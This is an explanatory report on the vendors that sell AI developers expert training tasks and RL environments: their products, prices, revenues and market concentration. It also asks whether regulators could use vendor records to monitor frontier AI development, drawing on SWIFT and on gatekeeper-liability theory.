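# Monitoring frontier AI development through its data and environment vendors

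## What data and environment vendors sell to AI developers

Data and environment vendors sell AI developers material for training models. The best known are Surge AI, Scale AI, Mercor, Turing and Handshake, all American. Their customers include frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general models) such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The industry began with people labelling pictures and text. Today vendors also recruit lawyers, bankers and programmers to write work tasks for AI systems, and build simulated offices where the systems practise. Developers often order this material to fix a particular weakness in a model, so a vendor's orders reveal something about what its customers are building.

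### How a model learns from tasks

Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it from the internet. This gives the model broad knowledge but little practice at completing tasks. They add that practice later, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

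Suppose a developer wants a model that can work in Excel. Barber and Denain give this example in a study based on interviews with people in the trade, which the research institute Epoch AI published in January 2026. A vendor writes a copy of the spreadsheet program. The copy, its files and the actions available to the model make up the *environment*. The vendor loads a sheet of raw sales records and adds a *task*, which is an instruction to make a pivot table (a summary that groups rows and adds them up) showing revenue by region. The *grader* is the test that scores the result, here by comparing the model's table with a reference solution. The model might open the sheet, select the records, insert a pivot table, put regions in the rows and revenue in the values, and save. The record of those steps is a *trajectory*. An AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, is an *agent*.

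A model learns very little from one attempt at a task. Suppose it tries the pivot table task 16 times and succeeds four times, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, for an average of 0.25. A common training method, group relative policy optimization, compares every attempt with that average, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25 (the standard version then divides by the spread of the scores). Training makes the steps in the four successful attempts more likely and the steps in the other twelve less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task, which is why buyers care so much about difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent at the start, and Barber and Denain note that a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about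 70 percent of the time.

*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a real research version of the spreadsheet example. It trained a small open model on 5,928 tasks in Microsoft Excel. The grader opens the finished workbook, recalculates it and checks the relevant cells against a reference copy. In one trajectory, the model reads a cell on two sheets to confirm that both hold the same street address, reads the value 15100 from the second sheet, writes it into a blank cell on the first, then reopens the file to check. On a public test of 912 spreadsheet tasks, better software tools raised the model's success rate from 12.0 to 19.3 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 23.4 percent.

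Surge AI has published results from a much larger environment, a fictional online retailer of computer parts with 23 software tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and other items. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 1,000 customer-support tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times, each time in a separate copy of the shop. Because these tasks have no single correct answer, experts wrote a rubric for each one, listing statements that a good answer must satisfy, and another language model checked the answers against it. The reward was the share of statements satisfied, so an answer that met six out of eight would score 0.75. After one pass through the tasks, the model fully solved 36.76 percent of a held-out set, up from 25.37 percent before training. It also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside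 tests of tool use. Surge sells environments and so benefits from this result, but the size of the improvement is plausible compared with similar work.

In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Barber and Denain found that some people use "environment" to mean a single software container with one task, while others use it to mean a whole collection. A copy of an office program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one. A vendor's count of environments sold therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the number of tasks.

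### The products

A developer that wants a better spreadsheet agent can buy several kinds of product. The simplest is an expert's answer. An accountant makes the pivot table, perhaps with a written explanation, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* lists long professional tasks in 30 fields, each with a specialist's reference answer. Vendors also sell rubrics. In *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, compares a rubric to the guide a professor writes for marking essays. He argues that people should write rubrics because a model cannot reliably spot its own mistakes in work such as a slide deck.

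Vendors also sell trajectories, which are click-by-click recordings of somebody doing a job. The developer trains the model to imitate the steps as well as the result. According to industry sources in Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese data trade, one recorded trajectory of a user's behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (very roughly $140 to $420), and a complete recording of a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan.

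The buyer of an environment gets the copied program, the tasks and the graders, and the model produces its own trajectories by attempting the tasks. An evaluation can consist of the same parts, but the developer keeps it out of training and uses it to measure the model. An employee of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

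The categories also overlap after the sale. A developer can use a model's successful attempts in the spreadsheet copy as examples for imitation, and *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) says that developers keep old trajectories and feed them into later stages of training. The vendor does not always know which use the buyer intends.

### From image labels to simulated workplaces

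For years the trade consisted of low-paid piecework, in which workers marked objects in photographs for computer-vision systems and sorted short texts by topic or mood. From about 2022, chatbot developers wanted people to write good answers and to say which of two chatbot answers they preferred. Demand then shifted towards environments for agents, a change that Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, dates to 2024. The workforce changed too, because a crowd worker who can pick the friendlier of two replies cannot judge whether a merger memo is sound.

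Agents that operate software first learned from recordings of people using real websites. *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes the shift to training on replica sites. Learning by trial and error requires thousands of simultaneous attempts, and sites such as Amazon block bots that behave this way, so startups built copies with names like Omnizon and Go Mail. One startup copied United Airlines' site so closely that the airline's lawyers sent a takedown notice. The startup then removed the logo and renamed the site Fly Unified. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI bought hundreds of replica sites for ChatGPT's agent.

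Newer products imitate a whole workplace. For one legal environment, Foody says, lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a real project and outlined all the emails, messages and files that would surround it; models helped fill in the documents, which went into copies of Google's office programs. Scale AI's *RL Environments* page offers a simulated company based on the anonymised records of a real mobile-game studio with 51 employees, covering 2023 to 2026. Scale AI said in a separate announcement that nearly half of its new training-data projects involve RL environments. Vendors still sell the older products, and a large order may well mix several of them.

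Most of the main vendors began in data labelling or recruiting. Scale AI, founded in 2016, built its business on labelling, and Meta has owned 49 percent of it since June 2025. Edwin Chen, who had worked on content moderation and recommendation systems at Twitter, Google and Facebook, founded Surge AI in 2020. Surge hires its contractors through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, and now markets environments as its biggest product. Mercor started as a hiring platform in 2023 and moved into AI training after the Meta deal led Scale's customers to look for alternatives. Handshake ran a recruiting network for college students for a decade before launching its AI data business in 2025. Turing, a startup founded in 2018 to match companies with programmers, began AI training work in 2022, when OpenAI hired it to help train a code-writing model.

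All five seek business from the same few buyers. Turing advertises that it serves nine out of nine frontier labs but doesn't list them. Handshake similarly claims all the frontier labs as customers in a job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer, RLE*, and Surge AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as partners. These are marketing claims, but they fit with Contrary Research's account of developers buying from several vendors at once.

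Besides these five firms, smaller vendors specialize in environments. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Some have since joined the larger firms. In July 2026, for example, Mercor bought Deeptune, which makes simulated office software. According to Riley (2026), *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, Mercor's experts write the tasks and graders, and Deeptune supplies the programs in which the tasks run.

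### What the material costs

Few prices in this market are public, and the Epoch AI study is the best collection of them. Barber and Denain spoke by phone or video with nine people at environment startups, frontier developers and smaller new AI labs, and received written answers from nine more. The interviewees are anonymous, and some of them are sellers. Several agreed that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and that $20,000 is possible but rare for complex software engineering. An environment costs from about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website to around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like the office messaging program Slack. The lower figure comes from Kourabi and Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, and the higher one from a single interviewee. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. Two founders said independently that an exclusive sale, in which the vendor may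 not offer the same material to anyone else, costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

These figures are enough to cost an imaginary order for the spreadsheet agent: one copied program and 300 tasks.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Copied spreadsheet program | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| 300 tasks with graders | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | $80,000 | $900,000 |
| Total if exclusive (4–5 times) | $320,000–$400,000 | $3.6–4.5 million |

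The bottom row is the least certain, because Barber and Denain do not say whether the quoted task prices already include some exclusive deals. The non-exclusive total agrees reasonably well with the contract sizes their interviewees reported.

Computing power adds a comparable sum. The environment startup Mechanize estimates it at $2,400 per task, or $720,000 for the 300 tasks. The estimate, from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), assumes that a developer uses each task five times. Each use involves 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at $15 per million tokens, for a total of $480. The estimate was a projection for a year ahead, and typical attempts when it was published used about 100,000 tokens. Mechanize also had an interest in persuading developers that expensive tasks are worth buying.

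The spreadsheet order is tiny compared with a frontier developer's budget. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, which would pay for about 1,100 such orders even at the high non-exclusive price. Foody's more recent figures suggest even larger purchases. Mercor's tasks cost between $50 and $10,000, with $2,000 as Foody's example of a custom price, and certain frontier developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. Probably no customer buys 50,000 tasks a month at $2,000 each, since that would come to $1.2 billion a year, more than half of Mercor's revenue at the time. Still, an overseer who wanted to read orders would face tens of thousands of tasks a month from a single buyer.

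The terms of sale affect how much an order could reveal. Much of Mercor's business is custom data, for which its most important customers each get a dedicated team. A custom order reflects the customer's own priorities. Mercor also sells ready-made datasets to several customers at once, which smaller labs tend to prefer. Buying one of these is weaker evidence of what the buyer is planning. A third arrangement is to hire out experts by the hour, with the customer directing their work.

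### The oversight question

Suppose governments restricted the building of autonomous general agents, meaning AI systems that can do most kinds of computer work for long periods without human direction. Could an overseer use purchases from these vendors to tell who was building one?

A buyer's orders may offer some evidence that it is building a general agent. Such an agent needs practice in many occupations, and Foody describes the frontier developers' problem as covering every kind of workplace, program and task in the economy. Foody also expects demand for tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours, and for simulated colleagues with whom the agent must cooperate. A company that orders all of this looks different from one that wants help with insurance claims. But the pivot-table task would be equally useful for training a modest office assistant or a general agent, so a single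 order of that kind couldn't show which one the buyer is building. The overseer would have to look at how broad a buyer's orders are, how long the tasks are and how they change over time, probably across several vendors.

No such restriction exists, and frontier developers build agents openly. According to The Star's article, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic all train agents on simulated software. Chinese developers publish their methods. For example, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes training on professional work in thousands of environments, which Xiaomi generated with its own AI agents instead of ordering them. Under present law, an overseer could use vendors' records to learn which skills a developer is paying for and how much it spends, but hardly anyone needs them to learn that the developer is building agents.

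The vendors have also become a policy issue because they sell to China. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, cites reporting that the six leading Chinese developers spend over $500 million a year with American data companies, and notes that almost no law governs these sales. Dagher wants the Justice Department to ban sales to listed Chinese developers and to make vendors establish, before any other sale, who owns the customer and what the data will train. These rules are meant to cut off buyers rather than to monitor AI development, but they would make vendors collect much of the information that an overseer of agent-building would want.

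## When a small group of suppliers can serve as a monitoring point

An overseer can use a supplier for *observation*, by reading its records to learn what buyers are ordering, or for *denial*, by making it stop serving a buyer. The ban Dagher wants on sales to listed Chinese developers is a form of denial. A *monitoring point* is a supplier, or a small group of suppliers, whose records would show an overseer most of what the buyers are doing. It has to support observation but needn't support denial, and some markets suit one much better than the other.

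### Observation and denial

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that international networks such as the banking system tend to grow around a few hubs, partly because new members gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A government with legal power over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also restrict other countries' use of the hub, or penalize them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

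The main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It sent its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone operator, and that investigators should ask the banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT kept a copy in Virginia, which made the subpoenas hard to resist, and for years the Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorists' money. This kind of observation worked only as long as the people being watched kept making transfers.

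In 2012, the European Union, under American pressure, prohibited messaging services from dealing with listed Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank, and Iran later made reconnection a priority in the negotiations over its nuclear programme. But a disconnected bank stops producing messages for an overseer to read, so denying access reduces the value of observation.

A government's legal powers affect whether it can use suppliers to observe other countries or to deny them access. Farrell and Newman point out that a large part of the world's internet traffic passes through American companies. Under the PRISM programme, the US government could compel those companies to hand over records about foreigners. But it had few legal means to make them shut out other countries, and successive administrations believed that an open internet served American interests. The United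 States therefore observed other countries on a huge scale but mostly didn't deny them access. The oil market allows neither, because it has too many sellers for any single point of control.

Proposals to oversee AI through cloud companies, which rent out computing power, also include both observation and denial. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) gives these companies four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. Keeping records and verifying are forms of observation, while enforcement can include denial. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes letting the US government require cloud companies to report high-risk customers and to refuse service to those of particular concern.

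SWIFT is an imperfect model for the data vendors. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a developer gains little from sharing a vendor with its rivals and may see a risk in it, so developers mostly lack the incentive that keeps banks in the network. SWIFT's records also identify the parties to a transaction, whereas an order for office tasks needs interpretation even when it names the buyer.

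### When a third party can police its clients

Legal scholars have asked a similar question about accountants and lawyers. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might have prevented but did not commit or mainly profit from. A gatekeeper in this sense prevents misconduct by withholding help that the wrongdoer needs, as when an accountant refuses to approve false accounts.

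Kraakman set four conditions for gatekeeping, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. There must be serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper must be missing or inadequate. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or what other suppliers are available. Legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent parties, who here would include every developer whose confidential plans an overseer could read.

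If governments restricted the building of autonomous general agents, the condition about penalties might not hold. Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, notes that direct liability works fairly well against established organizations, which have reputations to protect, money to pay damages and employees who may report wrongdoing. The large American developers fit that description. The case for involving vendors is stronger when the developer is abroad, beyond the reach of the overseer's courts, or when a company hides a project from its own staff. Under the demanding general test in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gatekeeper liability has to supplement direct liability and deter wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. For AI, the obvious alternative is to inspect the developers.

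The condition about private incentives is easier to meet, because vendors earn their money from a few large developers and would have a strong commercial reason to keep quiet about them.

The two remaining conditions correspond roughly to denial and observation. A vendor can prevent a project only if it supplies something the developer can't get elsewhere, but it can detect one by noticing what the developer is doing. Zittrain describes three relevant roles from Kraakman's article. A whistleblower alerts the authorities to possible wrongdoing. A bouncer turns away clients who fail a simple test, such as appearing on a list. A chaperone has a long relationship with a client and can both monitor and influence its conduct. An overseer who wants observation needs vendors to act as whistleblowers, who are useful even if the client could easily switch suppliers.

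Detection is still difficult. Accountants know the rules their clients must follow, but someone who writes spreadsheet tasks may not know which combinations of tasks should cause concern. Hu, who applied Kraakman's framework to people who hand over personal data, found that they often cannot tell why someone is collecting it. Hu proposes putting part of the burden on the recipient, by having the law presume that a recipient is likely to let the data reach wrongdoers unless the recipient declares otherwise. A similar rule for vendors would require a developer to state the purpose of each order. The vendor would not have to guess, though somebody would still have to check whether the statement was true. Hu also found that a recipient who is refused can go to someone less vigilant or more corruptible, or to a black market, a weakness that mainly affects denial.

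### Training data compared with computing hardware

The most developed argument for overseeing AI through its inputs concerns computing hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that hardware is governable because an overseer can detect it, exclude people from using it and measure it, and because a few companies control its supply. They rate hardware high on all four properties. They rate data medium on excludability and quantifiability, and low on detectability and concentration of supply.

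Hardware is easy to detect because a large AI system needs tens of thousands of chips, which can use as much power as tens of thousands of American homes and are housed in data centres that can cover several football fields. A set of 300 spreadsheet tasks takes up no noticeable space, so searching for the data would be hopeless. The vendor is a far better target for an overseer because it has a contract and invoices from the sale, as well as the experts who wrote the tasks.

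Data purchases can reveal more than data centres do about what a developer wants its models to do. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models are inside. To find out, the owner would have to monitor how customers use the machines, which raises privacy concerns. The same chips can also train a medical model or a coding agent. An order for 1,000 simulated legal projects, however, is direct evidence that the buyer wants a model to do legal work.

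Training data does much worse than chips on *excludability*. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip running one developer's work is unavailable to another. But people can copy data at almost no cost, a difficulty that Sastry and colleagues call the copy problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly classes AI training data as non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and describes its excludability as variable. A banned developer could get a dataset through a shell company or from another buyer, and a ban would not remove copies the developer already had. Copying also weakens observation, because the vendor's records show the original sale but not the copies.

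Custom tasks soften this problem because an expert has to write each one, and the expert's time can't be copied. Developers also drop tasks once their models have mastered them, so old copies lose much of their value. A vendor therefore has more control over the supply of new tasks than over the tasks it has already sold.

Hardware is also easy to *quantify*. An overseer can count chips and compare them by operations per second. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Tasks have no comparable unit. One task might take a person ten minutes and another 100 hours, and prices also vary widely. An overseer could record the number of tasks, the money spent or the hours of expert work. Hours are probably the most comparable across occupations, but they don't measure how much a model learned. Operations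 are also only a rough guide to a model's abilities, but they are a consistent one.

The 2024 ratings are least informative about *concentration*. The hardware supply is clearly concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines that only ASML produces. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new competitor can't appear quickly. When Sastry and colleagues rated the supply of data as unconcentrated, they were considering data of all kinds, including text that anyone can collect from the internet, and they were writing in February 2024, before environments for agents had become a major product. Sales of expert tasks could be much more concentrated than the supply of data as a whole. But dozens of small startups already make environments, which suggests that new vendors can enter this market far more easily than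 new chipmakers can enter theirs.

Excludability, the ability to keep people from using a resource, matters more for blocking access than for monitoring, which mainly requires detection and measurement. Copying is the worst problem with training data, but it therefore undermines a sales ban more than a monitoring scheme.

### The argument for monitoring vendors

The argument that an overseer could monitor frontier developers through their vendors has six premises:

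1. The vendors are few.
2. The vendors can see what their clients are training models to do.
3. An overseer can identify the vendors' clients.
4. An overseer can make the vendors report truthfully.
5. Developers cannot easily do without the vendors.
6. The method still works after developers learn about it.

If all six premises are true, an overseer who reads the vendors' records should be able to learn what the developers are building and keep that knowledge current. Denial depends on somewhat different premises.

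| Premise | Observation | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Few vendors | Makes it cheaper and more complete | Needed, or the buyer goes elsewhere |
| 2. Vendors see clients' aims | Needed | Needed only if the ban depends on the buyer's purpose |
| 3. Identifiable clients | Needed | Needed |
| 4. Truthful reports | Needed | Vendors must obey the ban; reports help to check that they do |
| 5. Vendors hard to replace | Developers must use vendors, but need not depend on them | Needed |
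| 6. Survives developers' knowledge | Needed unless the monitoring is secret | Needed, since a refused buyer knows about the ban |

The number of vendors affects how easily an overseer can monitor a developer, because the developer can split its orders among them. Suppose it wants tasks in 40 occupations and divides them evenly among five vendors. Each vendor sees only eight occupations and could reasonably conclude that the client makes specialized office tools. The overseer can see the full range only by combining all five vendors' records. The same method would work with 50 vendors, but it would cost more, and a record would be more likely to go missing.

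Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 4, because a vendor can report honestly and still name the wrong company if the developer bought through an intermediary. The task is harder for an overseer without legal powers, who must work out who the clients are from public evidence.

Only denial needs premise 5 in full. An overseer can learn a great deal from the vendors' records as long as developers buy from them, even if the developers could make the same tasks themselves. But a developer that wants to avoid attention and can easily replace its vendors can leave as soon as it learns about the monitoring. Premise 6 then fails because premise 5 is false.

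The New York Times revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was monitoring SWIFT payment records, yet in 2017 the European Commission still judged the programme an important tool against terrorism. Publicity did not end the monitoring because banks had no good alternative to SWIFT and most had no reason to want one. Cutting off access produced a stronger reaction. According to Farrell and Newman, American pressure over Iran led European politicians to discuss building their own payment channels, and a US decision to cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers pushed China to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. An overseer who wants vendors' records to stay useful therefore has reason to use bans sparingly.

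Several premises can also be only partly true, which compounds the loss of coverage. If vendors supply 60 percent of a developer's training tasks, the overseer has records for 70 percent of those, and the purpose is clear in half of the recorded tasks, then the overseer would know the purpose of about a fifth of the developer's tasks (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21). That might be enough if the fifth were a fair sample, because even part of an order covering 40 occupations would look broad. But a developer that knew about the monitoring could keep its most revealing tasks out of that fifth.

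### A dominant vendor that knows nothing about its clients' aims

A vendor that makes 95 percent of all sales in a market might supply experts by the hour, who work on the client's own computers under agreements that forbid them to tell the vendor what they are doing. The vendor's records would contain the client's name, the number of hours and the amount paid.

Cutting off a client's supply could work well in this market. If the overseer ordered the vendor to drop a client, that client would have to turn to other firms, which together hold 5 percent of the market and probably couldn't fill a large order quickly. How long the ban hurt the client would depend on whether it could recruit its own experts.

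Observation would hardly work, even though the vendor's dominance would make its records easy to collect. The overseer might learn that a developer had bought 200,000 hours of expert labour, but not whether the experts were writing tasks for a general agent, correcting a chatbot's medical answers or testing a finished product. If the vendor also recorded each expert's profession, the overseer could see how broad the work was, but still not what it was for.

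The overseer could try to get better records by forbidding the vendor to serve any client that didn't declare the purpose of its order. A client with no other supplier would probably comply. But the vendor couldn't check whether the declaration was honest, so the scheme would catch only careless developers unless the overseer could question the experts directly.

Suppose the market has 200 small vendors, each of which works closely with its clients to design tasks and knows exactly which weaknesses they want to fix. If one vendor banned a client, the ban would achieve nothing, because the client could go to another vendor the next day. Observation might still succeed if the overseer could require all 200 vendors to file reports and match clients' names across them. This would cost more than dealing with a single vendor, but the reports would contain the information the overseer wanted.

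## How concentrated the vendor market is

The actual market lies between these two extremes. A handful of American firms account for most sales of expert data to frontier developers, and several dozen smaller firms compete for the rest. Premise 1, that there are few vendors, is therefore roughly true for expert data as a whole but doubtful for environments alone. It is also much less useful to an overseer if developers make most of their training tasks themselves.

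### What the vendors earn

The best evidence is about Mercor, because the news site The Information obtained one of the company's financial documents. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary, Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Its annualized revenue, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by 12, reached $2 billion in June. This is more than twice the first-half revenue ($1.23 billion) because Mercor was growing so quickly.

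Mercor's payments to its experts offer a partial check. The document indicates that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, which would be $15.7 million a week in the first half of the year. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that in May Mercor said it was paying contractors more than $14 million a week. The two figures roughly agree, although both come from Mercor.

The only evidence for the other vendors is company statements, press reports and outside estimates. Many of the estimates come from Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Its *From Annotation To Expert Infrastructure* gives figures for Handshake, Scale AI and AfterQuery, a younger data vendor, and its *Labor and Distribution Edge over Fleet* covers Fleet, an environment startup. Sourcery's *Inside The $2.2B AI Research Accelerator* dates Turing's revenue figure to 2024. Two of the valuations come from 钛媒体's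 *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, which cites press reports about AfterQuery, and TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

| Vendor | Latest revenue figure | Kind of evidence | Latest valuation | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2.0 billion annualized, June 2026 | Leaked document (茄子) | $20 billion, late 2026 (TrustList) | Expert tasks, rubrics, evaluations, environments |
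| Surge AI | $1.2 billion, 2024 | Company figure (Contrary Research) | $24 billion, September 2025 (estimate by Forbes) | Expert data, rubrics, environments |
| Handshake | $1.0–1.1 billion annualized, 2026 | Outside reports (Contrary Research, Sacra) | $3.5 billion, January 2022 | Expert data, evaluations, environments |
| Scale AI | $870 million or $1.5 billion, 2024 | Outside reports (Contrary Research, Sacra) | $29 billion, June 2025 | Labelling, evaluations, environments |
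| micro1 | $500 million annualized, August 2026 | Outside report (Contrary Research) | $500 million, September 2025 | Expert recruitment for model training |
| Turing | $300 million annualized, 2024 | Company figure (Contrary Research, Sourcery) | $2.2 billion, March 2025 | Coding and science data, environments |
| AfterQuery | $100 million annualized, April 2026 | Outside estimate (Sacra) | $3.2 billion, September 2026 (钛媒体) | Training data |
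| Prime Intellect | Over $100 million annualized, July 2026 | Company figure (Contrary Research) | – | Environments, many of them open to anyone |
| Fleet | $60 million annualized, April 2026 | Outside estimate (Sacra) | – | Environments and software for running them |
| Mechanize | – | – | – | Software-engineering tasks |

A dash marks a figure that these sources don't give. None of them breaks revenue down by product, so the last column lists what each vendor sells but not how much of each. Scale AI's figure of nearly half for environments is a share of new projects, not revenue.

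The oldest figures are the least reliable. Surge has published no figure since its 2024 total, and in January 2026 Kourabi and Patel estimated its annualized revenue at closer to $1 billion. The two figures for Scale AI differ by more than $600 million, and both date from before it lost several large clients after Meta bought a stake in the company. Handshake's valuation is from 2022, three years before it sold any AI data.

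Vendors' revenues are also hard to compare because vendors may not all count revenue the same way. In Sacra's *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, White, whose company also sells human data, says that most vendors include the money they pass on to workers. Suppose two vendors each collect $900 million from clients and pay $600 million of it to experts. If one reports $900 million and the other reports the $300 million it keeps, the first appears to have 75 percent of the market when each has half. The $900 million figure is the useful one for an overseer because it equals what the developers spent.

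### The 75 percent claim

The *four-firm share* is the percentage of a market's sales made by its four largest sellers. Dagher writes that four American companies have more than 75 percent of "this market" and credits the figure to "one industry count". Dagher doesn't say who did the count, which four companies it refers to or what year it describes, and the original count is hard to find.

It is also unclear which market the figure measures. The sentence follows a passage about developers returning to vendors for more simulated workplaces and better grading, which suggests that it refers to environments. But the article as a whole is about training data, including experts' written demonstrations, and the three vendors it names, Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, all sell both.

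The revenue table allows a rough test for expert data as a whole. The nine vendors with revenue figures earn about $6.13 billion a year, using the lower figures for Scale AI and Handshake. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Scale AI earn $5.07 billion of that, or 83 percent. The table leaves out many vendors, such as Invisible, which sells to OpenAI. If the missing firms together earned $630 million, the four-firm share would be 75 percent. If they earned $2 billion, it would be 62 percent.

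So the claim is believable for expert data, but the calculation can't confirm it because it mixes figures from 2024 and 2026. The claim also depends on which vendors are in the top four. Scale AI may no longer be one of them, in which case micro1, a recruiter of experts founded in 2022, would probably replace it.

### Expert data, environments and all training tasks

Estimates of the market's total size differ so much that they could support almost any four-firm share. Contrary Research cites a figure of $2.6 billion for data labelling in 2026. That figure can't cover the same market as the table, because Mercor and Handshake alone take in about $3 billion a year. Wing VC's *Who Will Win the RL Environment Market*, an investor's analysis from 2026, estimates that traditional labelling is worth about $5 billion and growing by more than half each year. The $5 billion figure is much closer to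 the vendors' revenues.

Contrary Research also makes a much higher estimate. It starts with the nearly $700 billion that five large American technology companies will spend on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, counts half of that as spending on computing, and assumes that companies spend 10 to 20 percent as much on data. The result is $35–70 billion, which would give the four largest vendors a share of only 7 to 14 percent. But much of the $700 billion pays for computers unrelated to training models, and the 10 to 20 percent figure comes from the chief executive of Turing, a data vendor.

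Applying the same percentage to one developer gives a more sensible figure. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Ten to 20 percent of that is $1.9–3.8 billion. AI Engineer's write-up of its 2026 conference reports a higher estimate, by Sean Cai, that each lab spends $10–15 billion a year on data. The write-up notes that Cai doesn't establish what the figure includes. For OpenAI, it would be more than half of the projected computing budget. That seems too high for purchases from vendors alone, and might make sense only if it included the developers' own staff and the cost of generating data with models.

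The four-firm share for environments alone could be fairly low or very high, because none of the large data vendors publishes how much of its sales comes from environments. Wing VC describes about 20 young companies on a similar footing. If they had equal sales and no other competitors, the four-firm share would be 20 percent. But the large data vendors now sell environments too. If environments made up just a tenth of sales at Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Scale, the four would together sell about $500 million worth a year, more than eight times Fleet's entire estimated revenue.

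Estimates of buyers' spending don't show how concentrated the vendor market is. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic, apparently the largest buyer, was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments, and that developers' spending would grow three to five times into 2026. Even if Anthropic's spending started at $90 million and grew fivefold, it would reach only $450 million, less than half of the $1 billion the company had reportedly discussed spending. Purchases from the large data vendors may account for some of the gap, and some of the $1 billion may never have become orders.

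The broadest definition of the market includes every training task, whoever makes it. By this definition, the top four vendors' share is their share of purchased tasks multiplied by the fraction of tasks that developers buy. If four vendors make 75 percent of purchased tasks and developers buy 60 percent of the tasks they use, the four account for 45 percent of all tasks. If developers buy only 30 percent, the figure falls to 22.5 percent. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently been doing "substantially more in-housing", so the fraction they buy may be shrinking.

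Whether an overseer counts tasks or money also matters. Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained one model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. At the usual vendor price of $200 to $2,000 each, they would have cost $5–49 million. An automated process can produce such tasks for far less, so tasks made in-house can be a large part of a model's training but barely appear in estimates of spending.

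### Measuring concentration

The four-firm share doesn't show how sales are divided among the top four. The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* (HHI), which competition authorities use when they review mergers, does. It is the sum of the squares of all the sellers' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of 100 equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones.

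Suppose four vendors have 75 percent of the market and 25 small firms have 1 percent each. If the four leaders are equal, each has 18.75 percent, and the HHI is 4 × 18.75² + 25 × 1² = 1,431. If they have 40, 20, 10 and 5 percent, the HHI is 1,600 + 400 + 100 + 25 + 25 = 2,150. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, so only the second market qualifies, even though the four-firm share is the same in both. That threshold is a policy choice, and under the previous guidelines, from 2010, it was 2,500, which neither market reaches.

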